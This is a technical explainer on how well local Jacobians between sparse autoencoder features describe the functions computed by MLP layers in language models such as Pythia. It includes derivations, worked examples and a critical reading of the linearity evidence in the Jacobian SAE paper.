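# How well local Jacobians describe feature-to-feature functions through MLP layers

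## Features, MLP layers and the slope between two features

Mechanistic interpretability research tries to explain what a neural network computes in terms of its internal parts. Much of this work on language models describes the internal state on each token (a word or a piece of one) as a short list of active features. A feature is a learned direction in the model's internal vectors, with an activation value on each token. Many features correspond to something a person can recognise, such as Polish surnames or the first half of a contraction like "didn't".

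A list of features describes the state at one place in the model. To describe a computation, a researcher also needs to know how the features at one place produce the features at the next. The description that takes the least compute is a derivative, the rate at which a downstream feature changes when an upstream feature changes slightly. It is exact for a very small change on one token. How well it describes larger changes or other tokens depends on the shape of the function between the two features, and published descriptions of that shape for MLP layers seem contradictory at first.

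### What an MLP layer computes

A transformer, the design behind most current language models, keeps one vector of numbers per token and adds to it layer by layer. Attention moves information between tokens. The multilayer perceptron, or MLP, works on each token separately. In the older style of GPT-2 it multiplies the token's vector $x$ by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each of the resulting numbers, and multiplies by a second matrix:

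$$y = W_2\,\phi(W_1 x + b_1) + b_2$$

Each number in $W_1 x + b_1$ belongs to one neuron, and $\phi$ is elementwise, meaning it acts on each neuron separately. Much of the evidence on this subject comes from Pythia, a family of small open models in which $\phi$ is GELU, a smooth curve that stays near zero for strongly negative inputs and approaches the input itself for strongly positive ones. $\phi$ is the only nonlinear part of the formula. If it were linear, the whole MLP would reduce to a single matrix, and the slope between any two features would be the same at every input. Many newer models use a gated MLP, in which each neuron multiplies two linear functions of the input, one of them passed through a nonlinearity. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) uses models of this kind from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families.

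A single MLP neuron often responds to many unrelated things, which makes it hard to explain an MLP in terms of its neurons. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) compared neurons with features on subject-verb agreement in Pythia-70M. With features, fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the model's performance, while it took around 1,500 neurons to account for half. The comparison somewhat favors features, because some of those nodes bundled together whatever the features had failed to capture. Still, people rated the features as easier to interpret than the neurons.

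### How features come out of a vector and go back in

Researchers usually find features with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that learns to rebuild an activation vector from a few active features. The full set of features learned for one place in the model is a dictionary. An SAE has two halves. In the notation of Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, lightly adapted, they are

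$$p = W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}, \qquad a = \sigma(p), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,a + b_{\text{dec}}$$

In the encoder, each feature has its own row of $W_{\text{enc}}$, and the dot product of that row with $x$, plus a bias, is the feature's pre-activation $p$. A selection rule $\sigma$ then turns the pre-activations into activations $a$, most of which are zero. The decoder multiplies each feature's column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ by that feature's activation and adds up the results to get $\hat{x}$, an approximation of $x$.

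Three selection rules are common:

- ReLU keeps every positive pre-activation as it is and sets the rest to zero.
- JumpReLU keeps a pre-activation only if it exceeds a positive threshold $\theta$, which the SAE learns separately for each feature.
- TopK, which *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) applied to language models, keeps the $k$ largest values on the token and sets the rest to zero.

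Suppose four features have pre-activations of 2.5, 0.8, 0.3 and −1. ReLU keeps the first three, JumpReLU with a threshold of $\theta = 0.5$ keeps the first two, and TopK with $k = 1$ keeps only the first. When a feature switches on, its activation rises continuously from zero under ReLU but jumps from zero to about $\theta$ under JumpReLU. It also jumps under TopK, at a threshold that varies from token to token because it depends on the pre-activations of the other features in the dictionary.

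*Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, 2026) examines public TopK dictionaries for Pythia-70M, which hold 32,768 features each and keep 16 active per token. At the two layers Li uses most, the rebuilt vectors leave 12.5% and 14.8% of the variance unexplained.

Terminology varies. Li calls a pre-activation a "score" and an activation a "coefficient", and many papers call a feature a "latent".

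### The function from features to features

Put one dictionary just before an MLP and another just after it. The features of the first are upstream and those of the second downstream. Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, define a function that takes a list of upstream activations $u$ and returns a list of downstream activations $v$, in three steps:

1. Decode $u$ into an ordinary vector with the upstream decoder.
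2. Run the MLP on that vector.
3. Encode the MLP's output with the downstream encoder, selection rule included.

We write the whole function from $u$ to $v$ as $v = F(u)$. *SCALAR* (Fillingham, Gordon and colleagues, 2025) uses the same method to measure how strongly features at two places in a model interact, and calls each upstream-downstream pair of features an edge.

In step 2 the MLP receives the decoded vector, which lacks whatever the upstream dictionary failed to capture, so results about $F$ describe the MLP on a slightly simplified input. $F$ also leaves out the normalisation that a transformer normally applies before the MLP. This step rescales the whole vector, which makes every entry depend on every other. Fillingham and colleagues wanted the derivatives of a function that included this step, so they replaced the normalisation in their toy model with an elementwise function to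 keep the derivatives manageable.

$F$ has thousands of inputs and outputs, too many to look at together, so Farnik and colleagues reduce it to one input and one output. For a token with upstream activations $u$, they hold every upstream feature except $j$ at its value in $u$, vary feature $j$, and record downstream feature $i$. This gives a curve of feature $i$ against feature $j$. The values of the other upstream features are the curve's context. The context changes from token to token, and the curve may change with it.

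### The Jacobian, and why its entries make tempting edges

The Jacobian of $F$ is the table of all its first derivatives at one input:

$$J_{ij} = \frac{\partial v_i}{\partial u_j}$$

Each entry of the Jacobian gives the slope from an upstream feature $j$ to a downstream feature $i$. This is the slope of the curve just described, measured at the token's actual activation of feature $j$.

Farnik and colleagues found a pair of features in the 410-million-parameter Pythia model that both activate just before the "'t" of a negative contraction, on tokens such as "didn" and "couldn". The slope between them reaches about 0.4, so a small increase in the upstream feature raises the downstream one by about 0.4 times as much. This is far larger than is typical in the same layer, where the median pair had an average absolute slope of about 0.0007. The dictionaries were trained to make large slopes rare.

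A large slope does not mean that the upstream feature contributes much to the downstream one. Another pair responds to the word "there". In a sentence about old fishing line, the downstream feature was highly sensitive to the upstream one, with a slope that peaked at 0.33. But the upstream feature's activation never rose above 0.53, while the downstream feature's reached 4.8. Multiplying slope by activation attributes at most 0.18 of that 4.8 to the upstream feature.

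A circuit diagram shows features as nodes and their influences as edges, and slopes are attractive edge weights partly because they are cheap. With about 32,000 features on each side, the Jacobian for a single token has about a billion entries. But if each dictionary keeps only 32 features active, at most 32 × 32 = 1,024 of those entries can differ from zero, and for a GPT-2-style MLP Farnik and colleagues compute them all with three matrix multiplications and a few elementwise operations. (The zeros for inactive upstream features are a convention: $F$ starts by discarding any upstream feature outside the top $k$. They don't show that switching such a feature on would have no effect.)

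Without derivatives, measuring the effects of features means changing each one and rerunning the computation for every size of change. Marks and colleagues used derivatives to avoid these reruns. In their simplest version, two forward passes and one backward pass through the model estimate the effects of all features on the output together. Whether derivatives are faster depends on the task. Li timed a more elaborate graph, which also works out which features switch on or off after a change, and found that rerunning the model was faster for the numbers of changes tested.

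Each slope is also local to one token in one text. This suits circuit diagrams, which usually show how the model arrived at a particular output.

The last attraction is that their effects add up. If several upstream features change by small amounts $\Delta u_j$, then

$$\Delta v_i \approx \sum_j J_{ij}\,\Delta u_j$$

If the contraction feature, which has a slope of 0.4, falls by 0.2, and another feature with a slope of −0.1 rises by 0.3, the predicted change downstream is (0.4 × −0.2) + (−0.1 × 0.3) = −0.11. This is a first-order approximation, which replaces a curved function with the flat surface that touches it at one point.

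Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) build the diagrams in *Circuit Tracing* on the same additive principle. Each edge is the upstream activation times a derivative, and the edges leading into a feature sum to its pre-activation. The sum is exact only because they replace the MLPs with transcoders (wide, sparsely active layers trained to predict an MLP's output from its input) and hold the remaining nonlinearities fixed. They compare the resulting model to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function near one point and diverges from it further away. With the original MLP in place, the sum over slopes is itself an approximation of this kind.

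So the additive account needs checking, and the people who use it mostly treat its results as provisional. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a long theoretical treatment of deep learning, recommends treating large first-order scores as a shortlist of candidate edges and testing them by changing the features. Marks and colleagues ran such a test and found that the first-order estimates were accurate for most features but too small in the first MLP layer and the early part of the model. They measured effects on the model's final output, so their test doesn't establish how well a slope describes the step across a single MLP.

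### Three questions inside the word "linear"

Asking whether a slope describes the whole relationship between two features involves three separate questions, rather than the single question of whether $F$ is linear. Any combination of answers is possible.

With the context fixed, the curve is straight if the downstream feature changes at a constant rate as one upstream feature varies. For example, if the downstream feature goes from 1.0 to 1.4 to 1.8 as the upstream feature goes from 0 to 1 to 2, the curve is straight over that range, and the slope of 0.4 at any one point holds at every other point.

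The slope at one point on the curve can miss a threshold, a point at which the downstream feature switches between zero and a positive value. Suppose the downstream feature stays at zero until the upstream feature reaches 3, and then jumps to 0.9. The slope measured at 1 is zero, which is the correct derivative there but doesn't reveal the jump at 3.

The slope between two features may depend on the context. For example, a Polish-surname feature might raise some downstream feature at a rate of 0.4 in a family history and have no effect on it in a football report. The surname example comes from Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, but the numbers are only illustrative. They worry that an experiment on one input may show that the surname feature matters there, but not whether the downstream feature responds whenever the surname feature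 is active, or whether an English-surname feature would have had the same effect.

Straightness is especially easy to confuse with constancy across contexts. If a downstream feature is the product of two upstream features, $v = u_1 u_2$, then varying $u_1$ gives a straight line with a slope of 1 when $u_2$ is fixed at 1, and a straight line with a slope of 3 when $u_2$ is fixed at 3. A researcher could find a straight line in every context, yet no single slope would describe the pair. The second derivative $\partial^2 v/\partial u_1^2$ is zero everywhere, while the mixed derivative $\partial^2 v/\partial u_1 \partial u_2$ is 1. Varying one feature at a time can only detect the first of these, unless the researcher also compares the lines with each other.

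This explains much of the apparent contradiction in the literature. Farnik and colleagues describe the MLP as approximately linear between their dictionaries, while Dunefsky and colleagues object to derivatives through an MLP because they depend on the input. They can both be right, because each curve that Farnik and colleagues classify holds the context fixed, and a curve can be straight in every context even if its slope changes between contexts. A diagram of one prompt only needs the slopes for that prompt, but a general rule such as "each extra unit of the surname feature adds 0.4 to this downstream feature" requires the slope to stay the same across prompts.

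## What a slope is made of, and where curvature and context enter

The chain rule gives a slope in a GPT-2-style MLP as a sum over neurons. Each neuron's term is a fixed product of weights multiplied by one number that depends on the token, so the slope can change between contexts even when the feature-to-feature function is a straight line in each one.

### The chain rule, one step at a time

The derivation follows Farnik and colleagues. Raise upstream feature $j$ by a small amount $\delta$ and trace the change through the layer:

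1. The upstream decoder adds $\delta$ times feature $j$'s decoder column, $d_j$, to the decoded vector.
2. The first weight matrix carries this change to the neurons. The pre-activation of neuron $\ell$, written $z_\ell$, changes by $r_{\ell j}\,\delta$, where $r_{\ell j}$ is the dot product of row $\ell$ of $W_1$ with $d_j$.
3. The nonlinearity multiplies the change by $\phi'(z_\ell)$, its own slope at the neuron's current pre-activation.
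4. The second weight matrix and the downstream encoder pass the neuron's output on to feature $i$. Each unit of output from neuron $\ell$ adds $w_{i\ell}$ to that feature's pre-activation, where $w_{i\ell}$ is the dot product of feature $i$'s encoder row, $e_i$, with column $\ell$ of $W_2$.
5. The selection rule leaves the change as it is if feature $i$ is active, and otherwise sets it to zero.

Dividing by $\delta$ and adding up the neurons gives, for two active features,

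$$J_{ij} = \sum_\ell w_{i\ell}\,\phi'(z_\ell)\,r_{\ell j}$$

The in-weight $r_{\ell j}$ and the out-weight $w_{i\ell}$ come from the trained matrices and are the same on every token. The biases affect the slope only by shifting $z_\ell$. So as long as both features stay active, the slope between them can change only through $\phi'(z_\ell)$.

For GELU, $\phi'$ is near 0 when the pre-activation is strongly negative, 0.5 when it is zero, and near 1 when it is strongly positive. Its full range extends slightly past 0 and 1, from about −0.13 to 1.13 (*Wolkowicz-Styan Upper Bound on the Hessian Eigenspectrum for Cross-Entropy Loss*, 2026).

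Suppose only two neurons connect a pair of features, and the product of in-weight and out-weight is 0.3 for the first neuron and −0.2 for the second. On a token where their pre-activations are 2 and −2, $\phi'$ is about 1.09 for the first and −0.09 for the second, so the slope is about 0.34. On a token where the pre-activations are −2 and 2, the slope is about −0.24. The weights are the same on both tokens, but the slope changes sign because a different neuron is switched on.

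In a gated MLP each neuron's term has separate factors for the two readings it multiplies, as Shabalin and Piotrowski write out for Gemma.

### Why only active pairs count

With TopK dictionaries, step 5 sets the slope to zero for every inactive downstream feature. Slopes from inactive upstream features are also zero, by the convention of discarding everything outside the top $k$ at the start. Farnik and colleagues justify this convention by arguing that raising an inactive feature would leave $k+1$ features active, which the encoder could never produce.

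What remains is a $k \times k$ block:

$$J^{\text{active}} = \left(W_{\text{enc}}^{\text{active}}\,W_2\right)\,\text{diag}\!\left(\phi'(z)\right)\,\left(W_1\,W_{\text{dec}}^{\text{active}}\right)$$

The left bracket holds the out-weights of the $k$ active downstream features, and the right bracket holds the in-weights of the $k$ active upstream features. Computing each bracket takes one matrix multiplication, and joining them takes one more. The middle matrix is diagonal, so it only rescales each neuron's row. With $k = 32$ and 4,096 neurons, the joining step takes about four million multiplications.

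Automatic differentiation could also compute this block, but it would need $k$ backward passes. Using the explicit formula, Farnik and colleagues trained a pair of JSAEs on Pythia-70M in 72 minutes on average, compared with 33 minutes for one ordinary SAE. Since a pair contains two SAEs, computing the slopes added little training time.

### Differentiating again

How does the slope change when some upstream feature $m$ changes? The weights are constants, so the derivative acts only on $\phi'(z_\ell)$, and it brings in a second in-weight:

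$$\frac{\partial J_{ij}}{\partial u_m} = \sum_\ell w_{i\ell}\,\phi''(z_\ell)\,r_{\ell j}\,r_{\ell m}$$

If $m$ is the same feature as $j$, the product of in-weights becomes $r_{\ell j}^2$, and the sum gives the curvature of feature $i$ as a function of feature $j$. If $m$ is a different feature, the sum gives how the slope changes with feature $m$, which is part of the context. The formula holds in both cases as long as the set of active features doesn't change. *Feature-Function Curvature Analysis* (2025), a general method for explaining differentiable models, scores curvature and interaction separately for each input, along with the variance of the slope over a dataset.

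For a single neuron with comparable in-weights, little curvature implies little dependence on context, because if $\phi''(z_\ell)\,r_{\ell j}\,r_{\ell m}$ is large, then $\phi''(z_\ell)\,r_{\ell j}^2$ is large as well. This implication can fail for the whole layer for two reasons.

First, out-weights can be positive or negative, so one neuron's curvature can cancel another's while their mixed terms remain.

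The second is the size of the changes. Varying one feature changes one contribution to each neuron's pre-activation, whereas moving to another token replaces all of them. With an in-weight of 0.04 and an activation change of 2.5, the median upstream activation in Farnik and colleagues' data, the pre-activation moves by 0.1. GELU's second derivative never exceeds 0.8, so $\phi'$ moves by at most 0.08. If 31 other active features each shift the same neuron by about 0.1, in unrelated directions, their total is typically around $0.1 \times \sqrt{31} \approx 0.56$, and this total differs by around 0.8 between two unrelated tokens. A shift of that size can take the neuron's pre-activation from −0.4 to 0.4 and raise $\phi'$ from 0.20 to 0.80. The in-weight is invented, but the comparison depends mainly on the number of active features.

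Curvature also depends on the neuron's pre-activation. GELU's second derivative peaks at a pre-activation of zero, falls to zero at about ±1.41, and is slightly negative beyond that, according to *Wolkowicz-Styan Upper Bound on the Hessian Eigenspectrum for Cross-Entropy Loss*. Most of the sensitivity comes from neurons with pre-activations near zero. A neuron with a pre-activation of 5 has almost no curvature for any feature, and small changes of context barely affect its $\phi'$.

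For larger changes there is no need for second derivatives. If both features are active in contexts A and B, the difference between the two slopes is exactly

$$J_{ij}^{B} - J_{ij}^{A} = \sum_\ell w_{i\ell}\,r_{\ell j}\left[\phi'(z_\ell^{B}) - \phi'(z_\ell^{A})\right]$$

*Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) also looks for interactions at individual neurons, using crosscoders, which are dictionaries that span several layers. For each neuron and token, it picks the feature that contributes most and counts whatever the other features add to the pre-activation as interaction. This gives a conservative upper bound, because it includes those contributions even when a ReLU neuron is well above zero, where they add to the neuron's output but leave $\phi'$ at 1.

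Farnik and colleagues measured curvature in one upstream feature at a time, using steps of 0.005, and found it to be effectively zero for the vast majority of pairs. With 32 active upstream features, each downstream feature has 32 second derivatives of this kind and 496 mixed ones, which the measurement does not cover.

### ReLU(a + b − 1)

The smallest example of a straight curve with a context-dependent slope needs one neuron and two upstream features, $a$ and $b$:

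$$v = \text{ReLU}(a + b - 1)$$

If both features are either 0 or 1, this is the logical AND, which outputs 1 when both are on and 0 otherwise. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) uses it as the basic unit of a theory of how networks compute with many features at once. SAE activations are not limited to 0 and 1, so the values in between matter too.

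| Context | Curve of $v$ against $a$, for $a \ge 0$ | Slope at $a = 0.25$ | Slope at $a = 0.75$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $b = 1$ | equal to $a$ | 1 | 1 |
| $b = 0.5$ | zero up to $a = 0.5$, then rising | 0 | 1 |
| $b = 0$ | zero up to $a = 1$, then rising | 0 | 0 |

When $b = 1$, the downstream feature equals $a$, so one slope describes the whole curve. When $b = 0$, the curve has a threshold at $a = 1$. A researcher who varied $a$ only on tokens where $b$ was 1 would find a perfectly linear relationship and never see that $b$ mattered.

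With ReLU, second derivatives also do not reveal that $b$ decides whether $a$ has any effect. ReLU is straight on both sides of its bend, so $\phi''$ is zero everywhere except at the bend, where it is undefined. The curvature and the mixed derivative are therefore exactly zero at almost every input. GELU spreads the bend over a range of pre-activations, which gives a local measurement some chance of detecting it.

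One remedy is to add up the mixed derivative along a path between two inputs, so that a bend anywhere along the path contributes to the total. Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee do this in Integrated Hessians, which *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) reviews. Their uniqueness theorem requires the function to be twice differentiable along the path, which a GELU layer satisfies and a ReLU layer generally doesn't.

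Counting only active pairs hides the dependence further. In this example, the downstream feature is active exactly when $a + b$ exceeds 1, and the slope there is always 1. If a researcher collected slopes from a large dataset and left out the inactive pairs, the connection from $a$ would look constant, because all the evidence that it depends on $b$ would be in the omitted pairs.

### The product a·b

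An ordinary MLP doesn't multiply features together, but its neurons can approximate the product $ab$, whose slope for $a$ is always $b$. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025), a collection of hand-built transformer components, does it with three GELU neurons:

$$ab \approx \sqrt{\tfrac{\pi}{2}}\,\big[\text{GELU}(a+b) - \text{GELU}(a) - \text{GELU}(b)\big]$$

Near zero, GELU is approximately $z/2 + z^2/\sqrt{2\pi}$. The linear terms and the squares of $a$ and $b$ cancel, leaving the cross term, with an error of at most $\tfrac14(|a|+|b|)^3$.

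In the formula for second derivatives, the first two neurons' contributions to the curvature in $a$ cancel. Both neurons receive $a$ with an in-weight of 1, and their out-weights are about 1.25 and −1.25. At zero $\phi''$ is about 0.8 for both, so they contribute 1 and −1. Only the first neuron receives both $a$ and $b$, so nothing cancels its mixed term, and the mixed derivative is 1.

The cancellation is incomplete away from zero, but still good. With $b = 0.2$, the slope for $a$ goes from 0.197 at $a = 0$ to 0.182 at $a = 0.2$, so the function would look like a straight line on a plot. Doubling the context feature to $b = 0.4$ nearly doubles the slope at $a = 0$, to 0.379.

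Larger inputs need rescaling. *Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?* (2016) builds a similar gate from four neurons with any smooth nonlinear function, and makes it as accurate as desired by shrinking the input weights and enlarging the output weights to compensate. Shrinking the inputs by a factor of about ten gives a reasonably good approximation.

A layer can be nonlinear even if every one-feature curve through it is perfectly straight, for every feature pair and in every context. Its function can still contain the product of any set of different features, such as $u_1u_2$ or $u_1u_4u_7$, because each product is straight in each of its factors. With $n$ upstream features, a linear function has $n + 1$ coefficients, counting the constant, while a function that includes these products has $2^n$. As *Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?* points out, $2^n$ coefficients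 are enough to represent any function of $n$ on/off inputs. Straight one-feature curves therefore place no restriction on what the layer does when features are simply present or absent.

These constructions show what an MLP can compute, but gradient training may not find such weights, as Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) caution in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*. The constructions still show that a layer can produce straight curves without being linear.

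### An argument about averaging

A scaling argument, not a measurement, may explain why some slopes are stable even though slopes can depend heavily on context. Suppose $n$ neurons connect a pair of features, and the product of in-weight and out-weight has size $1/n$ at each neuron. Suppose also that $\phi'(z_\ell)$ varies from token to token, independently at each neuron, with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$.

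If all the products are positive, the connection is coherent, meaning that every neuron pushes the downstream feature in the same direction. The slope then has mean $\mu$, and its standard deviation across contexts is $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$. Individual neurons switch on and off, but their average stays about the same.

If the signs are random, the connection is a side effect of neurons that serve other features. This is a form of interference, which arises when features overlap because the network represents more of them than it has dimensions. The products now mostly cancel, so the mean slope shrinks to around $\mu/\sqrt{n}$ in size, while the standard deviation across contexts is still $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$.

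If each neuron's pre-activation follows a standard normal distribution, GELU's derivative has a mean of 0.5, by a formula for normally distributed inputs derived in *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form* (2025), and a standard deviation of about 0.45. With 100 neurons, a coherent connection then has a slope of about 0.5 ± 0.045. A typical incoherent one has a mean slope of about 0.05 in magnitude, with the same spread, so its sign flips on roughly one token in eight. By this argument, large slopes are stable across tokens, while the sign of a very small slope on one token is weak evidence of the connection's usual sign.

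The weak point is the assumption of independence. If some context feature pushes the same neurons in the same direction, their $\phi'$ values rise and fall together, and averaging cannot remove the part they share. With a correlation $\rho$ between neurons, the standard deviation of a coherent slope becomes

$$\sigma\sqrt{\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}}$$

At $\rho = 0.2$ and $n = 100$ this is about 0.2 rather than 0.045, and adding neurons would not lower it much. The second-derivative formula leads to the same conclusion. In a coherent connection all the products $w_{i\ell}\,r_{\ell j}$ are positive, so feature $m$ has little effect on the slope if its in-weights vary in sign from neuron to neuron, but its effect accumulates if they mostly have the same sign.

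The AND function shows both effects in one network. Hänni and colleagues compute the AND of every pair of features without giving each pair its own neuron. Each neuron reads a small random subset of the features, with weights of 1 and a bias of −1. To recover the AND of $a$ and $b$, they average the neurons that read both. The other features in each subset interfere, causing an error that falls roughly as one over the square root of the number of neurons, provided few features are active at once.

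For $a$ between 0 and 1, the slope of that average with respect to $a$ equals the fraction of the averaged neurons that are on. When $b = 1$, all of them are on and the slope is 1. When $b = 0$, a neuron is on only if it also receives input from some other active feature. If each neuron receives input from 2% of the features and five others are fully active, about 10% of the neurons are on, and the slope is about 0.1. Averaging makes the accidental influence of those five features small, but it does not reduce the influence of $b$, because $b$ feeds every neuron in the average.

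Some evidence suggests that training can produce coherent connections. Shi and colleagues describe a small network that Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim trained to apply ReLU to each of 100 features using 50 neurons. Under the usual squared-error loss, it handled half the features and ignored the rest. With a fourth-power loss, which penalises large errors more heavily, it spread each feature over 5 to 7 neurons, and each neuron served 10 to 12 features. The average slope from a feature to its own output was about 0.81, compared with 1 for a perfect solution. However, six neurons are few to average over, since by the arithmetic above, six independent neurons would give a slope of 0.5 ± 0.18.

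### The path around the MLP

A transformer adds the MLP's output to the vector that went in, so a feature can also reach the next dictionary by skipping the MLP. Fillingham and colleagues derive the slope for the whole block, with both paths and an elementwise normalisation $h$ in front of the MLP:

$$J^{\text{active}} = W_{\text{enc}}^{\text{active}}\left(I + W_2\,\text{diag}(\phi'(z))\,W_1\,\text{diag}(h'(\hat{x}))\right)W_{\text{dec}}^{\text{active}}$$

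The identity matrix $I$ is the skip path. For a single pair of features it contributes $e_i \cdot d_j$, the dot product of the downstream encoder row with the upstream decoder column. This contribution is the same on every token where both features are active, so the path is strictly linear. The derivation treats the downstream encoder as if it could process the two paths separately and add the results. This holds for the derivative while the TopK selection stays fixed, but not for TopK in general, because the largest entries of a sum needn't be the largest entries of its parts.

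The normalisation is a source of nonlinearity because its derivative $h'(\hat{x})$ changes with the decoded vector. The effective in-weights therefore vary, so the context can alter the slope in a second way. Fillingham and colleagues use a scaled tanh, an elementwise function that needs only one derivative per entry. For a vector of GPT-2 Small's width, 768, the usual layer normalisation would need a table of nearly 590,000 derivatives for each token, which is too many to compute repeatedly during training.

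The skip path can make a block look more linear than its MLP. If a feature passes through almost unchanged, $e_i \cdot d_j$ might be 0.9. Even if the MLP's contribution to the slope then varied between −0.1 and 0.1, the total slope would only vary between 0.8 and 1.0. Farnik and colleagues place their second dictionary on the MLP's output before the skip path is added, so the skip path cannot explain the straight curves they found.

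## Varying one feature in a fixed context: the sweep and scatter-plot evidence

Farnik and colleagues describe the MLP as approximately linear based on two experiments. In one, they swept an upstream feature across its usual range and classified the shape of the resulting curve. In the other, they lowered the feature by a fixed amount and checked whether the slope predicted the downstream change. They ran both mainly on JSAEs, whose training keeps slopes small. This matters for judging the results because small slopes make both experiments easier to pass.

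### Training dictionaries to have small slopes

A JSAE pair consists of one SAE for the MLP's input $x$ and one for its output $y$. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \text{MSE}(x, \hat{x}) + \text{MSE}(y, \hat{y}) + \frac{\lambda}{k^2}\sum_{i}\sum_{j}|J_{ij}|$$

The first two terms are the mean squared reconstruction errors of the two SAEs. The third is an L1 penalty, which penalizes the sum of the absolute slopes. Dividing by $k^2$, the number of active pairs, turns this sum into roughly the average absolute slope per pair. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much this average counts relative to reconstruction error. With $\lambda = 0$, the two SAEs train independently, and these ordinary SAEs serve as the comparison. TopK selection fixes the number of active features, so the objective doesn't need to penalize it.

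The MLP's weights stay frozen, so training can lower the slopes only by changing the dictionaries. The training procedure rescales each decoder column to length 1 after every step, so lower slopes have to come from different feature directions. Without this rescaling, the downstream SAE could halve all its activations and double its decoder columns, which would halve every slope and leave the reconstruction the same.

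Farnik and colleagues trained their SAEs on 300 million tokens from the Pile, with $k = 32$. Their main results come from layer 15 of Pythia-410M, and they repeated the experiments on smaller Pythia models. At first they ran the MLP on the upstream SAE's reconstruction during training, but this made training unstable because the downstream SAE's training data shifted every time the upstream SAE changed. They then switched to the model's actual activations for both SAEs.

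To choose $\lambda$, they trained pairs with different values of it and measured the share of slopes above 0.01 and how much the language model's predictions worsened when reconstructions replaced its activations. With $\lambda$ at about 0.5 for Pythia-410M and 1 for Pythia-70M, far fewer slopes were large than with ordinary SAEs, and the predictions were only slightly worse. An automated test of how well a language model could explain the features gave similar scores for both kinds of SAE.

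Raising $\lambda$ further made reconstruction worse, almost entirely in the downstream SAE. Farnik and colleagues leave the reason to future work. A heavy penalty may favor leaving out whatever depends on many upstream features at once. If so, some of the MLP's more complicated behavior would end up in the reconstruction error. That would matter for judging linearity, because the curves describe only the part of the MLP's output that the downstream dictionary captures.

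### The sweep

For each curve, Farnik and colleagues took the upstream activations on a real token and picked one active upstream feature and one active downstream feature at random. They then varied the upstream feature over the range

$$[\,0,\ \max(5,\ u_j + 1)\,]$$

with the context fixed, where $u_j$ is the feature's actual activation on the token. The median activation is 2.5, so a typical sweep runs from removing the feature to doubling it. In 92% of cases the upper end is 5. The range leaves out negative values, which SAE activations never take.

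They sorted the curves into three classes. A linear curve is straight over the whole range. A JumpReLU-like curve has the form $a\,\text{JumpReLU}(bu_j + c)$, so it is zero on one side of a threshold and straight on the other, with or without a jump at the threshold. This class also includes steps, where the downstream feature jumps from zero to a constant positive value. The third class contains all other curves.

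Of 10,000 curves, 88% were linear, 10% were JumpReLU-like and 2% were neither. The paper doesn't name the model used for this count. The sample size matches a scatter plot of 10,000 pairs from layer 3 of Pythia-70M, and the example curves shown with the count come from that plot. The percentages probably describe Pythia-70M rather than the larger model used for the main results.

About 88% of pairs are classed as linear, and in these the downstream feature stays active even when the upstream feature is removed. Both features in each pair are active on the token, so the downstream feature starts out positive. If it dropped out of the top 32 anywhere in the sweep, it would fall to zero and the curve would have a break. A curve still counts as linear if it has a threshold just beyond the end of the range.

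Farnik and colleagues plot twelve random curves from the third class. Most bend gently, so the slope at one point still gives a reasonable idea of the nearby curve. The researchers expect this 2% of pairs to contribute only a small part of the model's computation, but that is a guess, since the percentage doesn't measure how much those pairs contribute.

They repeated the classification on a million samples for each of several settings: different layers of Pythia-70M, 160M and 410M, different penalty weights on two of the models, and different dictionary sizes and values of $k$ on Pythia-70M. They report qualitatively the same results across models, with a noticeably higher share of linear curves for JSAEs than for ordinary SAEs. They write that JSAEs "induce additional linearity in the MLP" to some extent. Since the MLP's weights don't change, the extra linearity must come from which directions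 the features pick out.

### What the second derivatives can detect

Farnik and colleagues report near-zero second derivatives, based on histograms of the mean, mean absolute value and maximum of each curve's second derivative. They plotted the same three quantities separately for the curves that were neither linear nor JumpReLU-like.

The mean second derivative alone is weak evidence of a straight curve, because upward and downward bends cancel. It depends only on how much the slope differs between the two ends of the range. If the downstream feature jumps by 0.2, for example, the usual finite-difference formula with steps of 0.005 gives a second derivative of $0.2/0.005^2 = 8{,}000$ on one side of the jump and −8,000 on the other. These values cancel in the mean but show up clearly in the other two histograms. They are finite only because the step is finite, since the true second derivative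 doesn't exist at a jump.

### The scatter plot

The second experiment compares the slope with the effect of a single large change. Farnik and colleagues subtracted 1 from the upstream feature with the context fixed and recorded the change $\Delta v_i$ in the downstream feature. If the curve is straight, the change is $-J_{ij}$. They plotted $|\Delta v_i|$ against $|J_{ij}|$ for many pairs, and pairs with a straight curve lie on the diagonal.

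| Model and layer | Pairs in the count | On the diagonal | Off the diagonal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M, layer 15 | 10 million | 97.7% | 2.3% |
| Pythia-70M, layer 3 | 10,000 | 97.5% | 2.1% in a cluster, 0.4% scattered outliers |

The pairs in the cluster have a slope near zero but a large change in the downstream feature, mostly because the subtraction moved that feature across a threshold.

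In the scatter plot, 97.5% of pairs lie on the diagonal, although only 88% of curves are linear. The scatter plot is an easier test because it covers only the stretch between the feature's actual activation and a point one unit lower. A JumpReLU-like curve passes as long as its threshold lies outside that stretch. If both counts come from the same 10,000 pairs, at least 9.5 of the 12 percentage points of nonlinear curves must lie on the diagonal. The 97.7% figure is therefore not the share of linear functions, although it is the more prominent of the two in the paper.

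In the preprint's abstract, Farnik and colleagues describe the MLP as "approximately linear when rewritten in the JSAE basis". They removed that sentence from the abstract of the version published at a machine learning conference in 2025.

### Why small slopes make agreement easy

A high percentage of agreement between predicted and actual changes is less impressive if the two could hardly differ for most pairs. Farnik and colleagues sampled active pairs at random, and most active pairs have slopes very close to zero, with a median absolute value of about 0.0007 in layer 15 of Pythia-410M. If the sampled pairs are similar, always predicting no change would be off by less than 0.001 for about half of the pairs on the diagonal.

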